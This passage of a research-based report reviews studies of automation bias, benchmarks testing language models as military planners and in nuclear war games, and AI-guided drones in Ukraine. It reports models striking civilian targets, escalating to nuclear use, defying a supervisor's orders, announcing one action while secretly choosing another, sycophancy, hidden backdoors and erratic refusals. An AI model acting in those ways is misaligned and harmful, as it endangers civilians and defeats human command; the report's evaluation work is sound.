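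The images were also simple. A user can compare a wing tip with a picture in seconds, but could need hours to trace a real system's recommendation back through all its sources, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note can include even social media. However, real staffs have colleagues, lawyers and other sensors, which the participants lacked.

The West Point study also measured only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The failure over the Minab school was partly an error of omission if staff were relying on Maven to warn them. The aircraft experiments cannot show how common errors of omission are.

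The researchers also did not reproduce organisational pressure. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve a target, and think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. On either account, an officer's trust in the software may matter less than their orders. A cadet who would reject bad advice in a survey may still accept it when a superior wants 50 more targets by evening. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams, which could test this.

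### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Telling users how thoroughly a system has been tested has some of the strongest evidence behind it, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random and the cadets responded to them. But the descriptions were unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. Calling a system well tested makes people accept its bad advice as well as its good advice, so the label helps only if the tests match the conditions in which the system is used.

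Explanations also change behaviour. In the Israeli experiments, more information removed the preference for human analysts, and the abstract reports that participants evaluated the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. Reducing aversion to the software is a gain only if people become more willing to approve good recommendations without also approving more bad ones. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the advice independently, while simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust.

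A general warning that the machine may be wrong does not seem to be enough to stop people from deferring to it. Dobos and colleagues gave their cadets such a warning and think it may be why the cadets ignored the labels. But Holbrook's robot also told participants that it was fallible, and they still deferred to it in most cases where it disagreed with them. Neither study compared warned participants with unwarned ones.

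The evidence for training is promising but indirect. An army could test it by randomly assigning units to take a course now or in six months, then giving all of them a realistic system with planted errors before the second group takes the course. Researchers would need to count both the bad recommendations people accepted and the good ones they refused, since a course that only made officers suspicious would also reduce the number of bad recommendations they accepted. Some of the planted errors should be old database entries that trigger no alert, because an officer can learn to question a doubtful label and still not ask when the building was last checked.

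## Tests of language models as military advisers

In the experiments on deference, each piece of advice was a label or a short opinion that was either right or wrong. A language model's advice to a commander can be several pages long, contain no false sentence, and still omit the most important fact. Researchers have therefore had to test such advice in other ways, and their results depend heavily on the method.

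### What command posts ask of language models

Armed forces want language models mainly to summarise intelligence, draft courses of action (the alternative plans from which a commander chooses) and rank targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for such work. Defense Llama, Scale AI's military version of Meta's Llama 3, drafts courses of action and analyses adversaries. Thunderforge, a project of Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft plans and orders and test them in automated war games. Maven reportedly uses Claude for some of the same jobs.

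These jobs are harder to test than image recognition. A detector picks a label from a fixed list, so testers can compare the label with the real object and calculate precision. They can't score a plan this way because there is no single correct plan to compare it with. Language models also normally generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different plans. Rewording the question can change the plan too.

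*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. The task has no answer key, so the models are graded against a checklist. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and listed 1,257 points, each either something a competent staff should include or a mistake it should avoid. Twenty models then wrote mission analyses, and another model graded them.

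The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, the briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when the model had to infer it. Six in ten failures were omissions. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 referred to "willing regional partners", which did not tell staff whom to call, although a table it cited three times named seven partner governments.

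The planners wrote no briefs of their own, so nobody knows whether a human staff would do better than 62 percent. The test does show that reading a brief for errors is a poor way to check it, because an officer would also have to know what it leaves out.

### The Red Lines benchmark

Drinkall's benchmark addresses the narrower question of whether a model picks unlawful targets. Six fictional countries fight an air war over 14 turns. One language model plays all six, and each country takes up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. After each turn, the software summarises what happened and the countries respond. Half of the actions are strikes: five on military targets such as an airbase, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" ones such as a port or a power station.

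Drinkall ran this war 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and set ten of each model's runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. The civilian and dual-use target rates are the average number of strikes per run on each type of target. A strike on a civilian target breaches the rule of distinction. The law treats a dual-use site as either a military objective or a civilian object, so striking one may be lawful but needs careful assessment.

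| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about a third | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

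The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but it affected some models' dual-use strikes. Gemini chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe. Llama chose 48 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed no significant regional difference. With only ten runs per model in each region, this is weak evidence of regional bias, and the model clearly mattered more than the region.

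Drinkall also assigned each strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, based on three real attacks. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model with one question at a time would not show this increase.

The rates are less alarming when compared with random choice. Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, and random picks would include 42 civilian strikes and 42 dual-use ones. All three models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, though not reliably. The targets were also accurately labelled, and an officer who saw "civilian hospital" among proposed strikes would know to reject it. The benchmark measures whether a model will choose a target labelled as civilian, but cannot show whether it would detect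 a mislabelled one, like the school in Minab.

A model that answers questions about the law correctly may still not follow it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o tied for the highest score, 95.4 percent, but it hit civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs.

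### War games from 2024 to 2026

Drinkall adapted the simulation from a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, who let five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run fictional countries. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first, and most occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons, although peaceful actions remained more common than escalation. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine*, their paper, found that the models were more aggressive than the experts. It is one of the few studies in this field with a human comparison. The models in both studies are now obsolete, and the studies matter mainly because later researchers built on their methods.

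A 2025 experiment found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

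| Highest level reached, share of appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported that 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. That share is higher than the rate for any single model because a game counts if either side reaches the threshold. The thresholds are also cumulative, so the figures for tactical use can include a model that threatened a strategic strike without first using a tactical weapon.

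No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in one of its six appearances in open-ended scenarios and in all eight of its appearances in scenarios with a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

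The 14 percent figure for all-out war needs correcting because it includes simulated accidents. Payne's software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident. This caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, while Gemini started the only deliberate one. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals count the accidental wars as the model's behaviour. The objection is sound, but it does not show that GPT-5.2 was restrained, since the model had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other.

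In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report a calmer result. AI played both of the nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis, and they made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected escalation after reading Rivera's and Payne's work, so they raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had eight models choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios instead of playing a game. About half of the scenarios were crises that could escalate. The researchers repeated every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly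 all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended actual use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

GPT-5.2 looks far more dangerous in Payne's study than in Jensen's, partly because Payne's counts results per game and Jensen's counts them per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an 8 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn will do so at least once in 74 percent of 16-turn games, and a model with a 23 percent chance will do so in 98 percent. A model can therefore engage in nuclear signalling in nearly every long game and still show restraint in most single answers. The difference in nuclear use is harder to explain this way, because a 2 percent chance per turn gives only a 28 percent chance per game. These calculations treat the turns as independent, which they are not, and the remaining gap probably reflects the pressure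 that builds up during a game.

### How the advice goes wrong

In Jensen's escalation scenarios, all five runs of the same prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 percent of prompts and Gemini for 13 percent. An officer who asks once cannot know whether a second attempt would produce the opposite advice. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

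*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models and found that each one's written answers varied in substance as well as wording. The answers varied less when the models had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer sensible ways to respond.

Small changes to the question also affect the models' advice. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2. Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect, with an average rate of 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. That difference is not necessarily bias, since some of it may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

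**Confident error.** *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical problems based on real wars since 1945, with names and places disguised. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its decisions. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 percent of the information, and to 0.52 when they removed 60 percent. Replacing 40 percent of the information with conflicting reports did more damage than removing it, cutting the score to 0.48. The models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. They tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other, or to rely on whatever was easy to compare, such as troop numbers.

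This failure is relevant to Minab, where an analyst's note contradicted the target database. Even if someone had connected the system that held the note to the database, a language model might have followed the wrong source and written a confident summary.

Small models, which can run on a laptop without a network connection, gave recommendations that complied with the law of war in only 31 to 39 percent of cases, compared with 85 to 92 percent for the three leading commercial models. Compressing the small models further to save memory cut compliance to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. A unit may have only a small model to consult if an enemy jams its communications. The exact scores deserve some caution because three of the tested models also served as judges, though they used checklists written by military lawyers.

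A model can also fail by declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief on one MA-Bench scenario and four out of five on another. In Li's study, the commercial models refused problems based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union. A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how lawful its answers were, since GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied with the law less often when it did answer.

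The way a language model describes each option can influence the person who decides. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 called a set of nuclear strikes "controlled but decisive". When setting out the known facts on MA-Bench, the models made mistakes from the benchmark's list in 44 percent of opportunities, for instance by treating an unconfirmed report as certain. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of sycophancy, in which a model tells its users what they want to hear, for example by playing down expected civilian deaths that would complicate a mission. Drinkall argues that fluent explanations make automation bias worse. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured how officers' decisions change when a model rewrites the same facts.

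An enemy can try to corrupt a model's training data or feed it false reports during an operation. Someone with access to the model could also build in hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that experiments have demonstrated such attacks on advanced models, and that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety testing. Among the military benchmarks, Li's comes closest to testing this kind of manipulation, but its contradictory reports were inserted at random, whereas an opponent would choose the false report most likely to change the decision.

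### Do the simulations exaggerate the danger?

Critics of the war games say a simulated crisis encourages drama. Payne's game named a winner even when neither side had won outright, so it gave no credit for a settlement that suited both. Conceding anything brought a model closer to losing. The briefing also described one side's leader as unpredictable, which may explain some of the erratic behaviour that Payne attributes to Gemini's character. War on the Rocks says the paper is more carefully qualified than most headlines about it.

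According to the blog post *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie object more broadly that war games are useful because they show how people think under pressure, and that a model's moves are no substitute for that. They are right that we can learn little from a model's play about how real leaders would behave. But a military that plans to use a model to draft options still needs to know what the model tends to recommend, and a war game is one way to find out.

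Prompts and the lists of actions offered to the models clearly affect some of the results. Drinkall accepts that the models may have been more aggressive because half of the listed actions were strikes. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of escalation prompts with an extra option, "None of the above", the models chose it 19 percent of the time. This sensitivity weakens any claim that a given model is inherently aggressive. But it gives commanders little reassurance, because real staffs also write prompts under pressure, with deadlines and talk of national survival.

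Because models are sensitive to prompts, better prompts might also improve their behavior. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reruns Rivera's experiment with changes to the prompt, including an instruction to write down thoughts on de-escalation. Li and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering raised their legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, a small but useful gain.

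Newer models behave differently, and in some respects better. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4 on MA-Bench's main scale, where a perfect brief scores 1, and it made the fewest listed mistakes of any model in the main comparison. The most recent OpenAI model in Payne's and Jensen's studies was GPT-5.2, so it is unknown whether newer models also escalate less. Models of the same generation also differ so much that an average trend is a poor predictor of how the model a force buys will behave.

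### What a valid test would need

A valid test would examine the whole system a staff uses, including its instructions, documents and software tools. Jensen and colleagues point out that such a system may behave differently from the model alone. The test would repeat each prompt, vary the wording and the country involved, and count omissions and refusals as well as errors. Some of the documents should contain old or contradictory entries, and some tasks should have a deadline.

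Such a test would also need one group of officers to do the same task without the model, to provide the missing baseline. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues left this out because one brief takes a planning team a week or more, but a defence ministry could spare a team for ten such weeks. Other officers should receive the model's advice and make the decision, since a bad recommendation that everyone rejects does less harm than a subtly bad one that most accept.

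Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon adopt standards for buying decision-support systems based on advanced AI. Suppliers would have to show that a system resists manipulation and reliably follows its users' intent. The system might also have to produce a readable and faithful record of its reasoning, and suppliers might have to declare where nobody can explain its output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want realistic "military ranges" for stress-testing these systems. These requirements are sensible, but they don't set a maximum failure rate.

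That number determines how large a test has to be. If a model picks no civilian target in 30 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, in conditions like those of actual use. They would have to repeat much of the testing whenever the supplier updated the model.

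## Drones in Ukraine that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen

With terminal guidance, a pilot picks the target and software then steers the drone into it, often after the pilot has lost contact. The pilot therefore decides before the software acts, whereas a staff officer can reject a language model's plan after reading it.

Ukrainian and Russian forces use this guidance mostly on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small four-propeller aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from the drone's camera. Most explode on impact. Ukrainian industry can build more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in December 2025 that his forces used drones of some kind in about 60 percent of strikes on front-line targets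 (Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025)).

### Why jamming led to onboard guidance

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone needs one radio link to steer it and another to receive its video. Jammers drown out those signals with noise on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. A drone attacking that equipment therefore tends to lose its link just before impact.

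A drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 15 seconds to cover the last 300 metres to its target. A truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour moves 150 metres in that time, so a drone that flies straight on will miss it. A parked vehicle is easier to hit. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, says that when hills or buildings block the signal near the ground, pilots climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia carries it there. This is much less precise against anything as small as a doorway. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that the team lost 31 percent of its sorties to enemy jamming and about 3 percent more to Ukraine's own jammers.

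Onboard guidance avoids this problem because the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammed area. It also helps when nobody is jamming. Bondar's interviewees reported signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. Russia has taken the same approach. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reports that Russian developers announced serial production in May 2025 of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has set.

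The main alternative is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries a signal that can't be jammed. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable can snag, and a drone that circles may tangle it. The price of a 50-kilometre spool has also risen from around $300 to around $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet. But cable preserves human control better than self-steering does, because the pilot sees the target until impact and can still turn the drone away.

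### From the pilot's mark to impact

The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches for a target, confirms it by eye and marks it on the screen. Software then looks for the same object in each frame of video and steers the drone towards it. Simpler versions follow a patch of pixels. Newer ones add a neural network trained on pictures of vehicles and people, which can recognise a truck again after it has passed through a shadow.

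That network can also change which object the pilot has marked. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told the Reuters journalists Pavlov and Hunder that the software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he places the point while the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the software adjusts the point to the car. This helps when there is only one car on the road, but if an ambulance is driving just behind a military truck, the software might choose the wrong vehicle, and the pilot might not notice from that distance.

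Some products also suggest the target. ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on that Bondar describes, detects possible targets automatically, and its categories include infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. The Ukrainian defence ministry says a human operator makes the final decision. If so, the pilot has much the same job as an analyst checking Maven's yellow boxes, but has less time and a worse picture.

A pilot's control after lock-on depends on the system and the radio link. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, a pilot who still has contact can make small corrections, for example towards the thinner armour of a tank. With LITAVR, an interceptor that hunts other drones, the pilot can still control thrust and detonate the drone remotely, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*. Without a radio link, the pilot can do none of this.

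The pilot is in the loop when marking the target, on the loop while the signal lasts, and out of the loop after that. The guidance is useful because it works despite jamming, but jamming also prevents the pilot from calling off the attack. The duty to cancel an attack on a civilian target still applies, but the pilot cannot carry it out without a signal, so most of the care has to be taken before the drone locks on.

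### What the reported hit rates are worth

Bondar's study is the usual source for the benefit of terminal guidance. It gives a success rate of 10 to 20 percent without the guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but they are estimates from interviews, not trial results. The study describes the gain as three to four times, but its ranges imply a gain of 3.5 to eight times.

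The 80 percent hit rate was predicted before most of the evidence for it existed. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units' hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and to as little as 10 percent for new pilots. The official predicted a rate of about 80 percent with AI, which was not yet widely used for this purpose (The Christian Science Monitor). In 2025 Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the guidance company The Fourth Law, said that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20 to 80 percent (Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*). He gave Litnarovych a more modest estimate, a two- to fourfold gain (*Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*). Azhnyuk sells the product and was one of Bondar's interviewees, so these figures do not independently confirm one another.

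Jajcay's count of his own team's sorties is better evidence, though it covers only one team, and none of the drones had the aid. He found that in 43 percent of sorties the drone hit the intended target and exploded. In about another 10 percent, the drone hit but the charge did not go off. The success rate was between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming.

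His numbers give a rough upper limit on what guidance could have added. If it had saved every sortie that enemy jamming brought down, and those drones had exploded as often as the others that hit, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 68 percent. That is a large gain, but less than a doubling. The estimate is also generous, because jamming probably brought down some drones before their pilots had found anything to lock on to.

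Terminal guidance very probably raises hit rates. Mex said that without it he had no chance of hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. A fourfold gain is plausible for a new pilot under heavy jamming, but much less plausible for a good crew. Any figure goes out of date as the enemy adapts. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling (Euromaidan Press (2025)).

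The national totals are not enough to calculate a reliable hit rate. Syrskyi reported 81,500 targets destroyed or damaged by drones in November 2025 and more than 304,000 drone missions. Dividing targets by missions gives 27 percent, but the missions may include reconnaissance flights, and two drones may have hit the same vehicle.

### A chain of probabilities

A strike succeeds only if the drone reaches the area, stays on its target to the end and explodes. In an example with invented probabilities, the self-steering aid changes only the chance that the drone stays on its target.

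| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the area and the pilot marks a target | 80% | 80% |
| Stays on the target until impact | 40% | 85% |
| Charge explodes | 90% | 90% |
| All three | 29% | 61% |

The hit rate roughly doubles. Even if the lock never failed, the rate would reach only 72 percent, because some drones would still crash on the way or fail to explode. A unit that reports 80 percent may have more reliable drones, or it may count only the flights in which the pilot got a lock. Two units can therefore accurately report very different rates for the same equipment.

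This calculation is the same whether or not the pilot chose the right target. Suppose 5 percent of the targets pilots mark are mistakes, such as a farmer's van or a friendly vehicle. Without the aid, 288 of 1,000 drones hit, and about 14 of those hit something the pilot should not have attacked. With the aid, 612 hit, including about 31 that hit the wrong thing. Because each drone hits more often, a force could launch fewer and avoid the increase, but a force with plenty of targets would probably launch just as many.

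The 5 percent might also change. A pilot who flies manually and keeps the link sees the target grow until impact and may recognise the van in the last seconds, while one who locks on from a kilometre away decides from a smaller image. But flying an FPV drone by hand takes great concentration, and a pilot freed from it could focus more on identifying the target. The published hit rates don't show which effect is larger, because they seldom separate hitting the marked object from having marked the right one. Jajcay's count is an exception, since he required correct identification.

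### How many drones have it, and at what price

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Later reports differ on how common it has become. In November 2025 Pavlov and Hunder described dozens of systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones, which suggests a small share of the millions Ukraine uses. At about the same time, the Kyiv Independent called AI fairly standard on FPV drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* (2026) counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in combat use and sets a goal of equipping 100 percent of front-line drones with the technology, but doesn't give the current share.

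Price is unlikely to keep the technology from spreading. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, and an FPV drone with it built in sells for $448, about 10 percent more than one without it. If the plain drone costs $407 and hits 20 percent of the time, each hit costs about $2,040. Doubling the hit rate would bring that down to $1,120, and quadrupling it to $560. Even on the lowest of Azhnyuk's estimates, the savings would be many times the price of the module.

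The module also shortens training. Jajcay puts the basic Ukrainian pilot course at about five weeks and says that becoming highly proficient can take months. Bondar's interviewees said soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. This is a great advantage for an army short of people, and the module makes less capable operators much better at hitting targets. But it replaces only flying skill, and learning to lock on in half an hour does not make a soldier any better at choosing targets or at telling a Ukrainian pickup from a Russian one.

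### How a lock fails

A tracker that follows pixels can lose a truck when it drives into shade or behind trees, because the pixels change. Smoke has a similar effect. The software also has little to recognise when a distant target is only a few pixels wide. In a Ukrainian field test that the Kyiv Independent watched, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the practice car. Thermal cameras help in the dark but are expensive. Jajcay writes that few FPV drones could fly at night, in a country where winter nights last 14 hours.

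What a drone does after losing its lock matters as much as how often it loses the lock. It could fly on, return control to the operator if there is a link, or break off the attack. If it instead searched for the nearest similar object, it would be choosing its own target.

**Decoys and disguise.** Bondar reports that inflatable tanks and false guns confuse recognition software, but also that AI can see through disguises that deceive people. Both can be true of different decoys. An analyst told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that Russia repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them after Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, so that they would no longer match the stored images. A drone that hits an inflatable tank wastes $448, whereas one that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military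 one can kill people.

Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish between a tank and a person, but not reliably between a Russian soldier and a Ukrainian one, "or even a soldier and a civilian". She blames training footage from cheap analogue cameras. Better cameras would help with uniforms and markings, but no camera can show whether the man in an unmarked car is a soldier. The pilot needs another source for that, such as a reconnaissance drone that has followed the car from a Russian position.

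**Missed targets.** An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, including tanks in fields. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said the company's model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty and that he expected the next version to match the best pilots. The percentages he showed appeared above individual vehicles on a screen, so they look like the model's own confidence scores rather than a measured success rate.

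People can walk up to a target after a drone has locked on to it. Bondar puts the average recognition range in combat at about one kilometre. A drone that locks on at that distance and flies at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to reach the target. In that time, a woman could come out of a house and walk up to the targeted truck. Even if the drone tracked the truck perfectly, it would hit the truck with her beside it. A better hit rate would not help, because the software is already working as intended. A pilot with a live link could turn the drone away or detonate it early, if the system allows that. Locking on later also leaves less time for someone to approach, but the drone may have to fly into jamming first.

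### Training and testing on battlefield data

Ukraine can offer developers years of drone video from a large war, which few other countries can. Its defence ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, the software that gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield. On 12 March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine would open millions of drone videos and other battlefield data to Ukrainian companies and allied countries (Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*).

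The developers submit their code to a secure platform, which trains the model on the footage there, and they cannot copy the data, a ministry official told UNITED24 Media. More than 100 companies use a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which the ministry set up with Palantir. It focuses on intercepting enemy drones, and its images cover different weather, times of day and types of sensor. A drone in the air is an easier target, both legally and for the software, because civilians are seldom near it.

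This approach addresses distribution shift because the models are trained on footage from the front where they will be used. However, developers told Euromaidan Press that the footage varies in quality and that sorting and labelling it is among the most expensive parts of the work. The ministry's examples of labelled targets are tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, all of them military. A model also needs many labelled pictures of tractors, ambulances and people carrying shovels to learn what not to target. If the data contain few of these, developers will also struggle to measure false alarms, as with Lavender.

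The ministry reports that Avengers Labs' system detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds for each item. It publishes no other performance figures for the system, so a figure for precision, the share of marked items that really are enemy equipment, is again missing.

According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Brave1 tests whole systems through a programme called "Test in Ukraine", in which foreign companies try out drones and AI in conditions close to combat and get feedback directly from front-line users. Soldiers will quickly report a drone that keeps losing its lock, but they are less likely to report one that hit the wrong van, because the camera is destroyed on impact and often nobody goes to look. Another drone overhead could film what was hit, and testers could compare the video with what the pilot thought they had marked.

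They would have to keep doing this. Bondar writes that developers must continually retrain recognition models as the enemy changes its camouflage, and The Fourth Law says that soldiers can install its software updates in minutes. Updates can therefore bring corrections to the front quickly, but they can also introduce new faults before anyone has flown enough missions to find them.

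## Drones that choose their own target: the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no pilot had marked a target. They say Russian operators sent the drone to the station and left its software to choose a target there. With terminal guidance, by contrast, a pilot sees the target before the software takes over. If the investigators are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon system. Earlier claims that such weapons had killed people were based on weaker evidence.

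### The attack

Russian forces began attacking petrol stations in the city that morning, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). In the evening, RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported the regional governor's statement that an attack drone had hit the grounds of one station and damaged cars there. The State Emergency Service counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, according to the news site Glavnoe (2026). The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

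The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), which looks like a small model aeroplane. Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous AI drones in Zaporizhzhia in May. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) dates the first interceptions to late June. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, Serhiy Beskrestnov, who examines captured drones for Ukraine's forces, said Russia was now using the autonomous Molniya in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale. He added that drone detectors did not work against it, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026) reported. Many detectors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, which these drones apparently do not send.

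### What the investigators found

The New York Times published the Ukrainian findings on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), from the independent Russian news site, summarises the findings and describes what the Times reporters had and had not seen for themselves.

The drone carried a video camera but had no antenna for communicating with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This is strong evidence that nobody was flying it when it exploded, but it reveals little about who or what chose the target, because a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio link to a pilot either.

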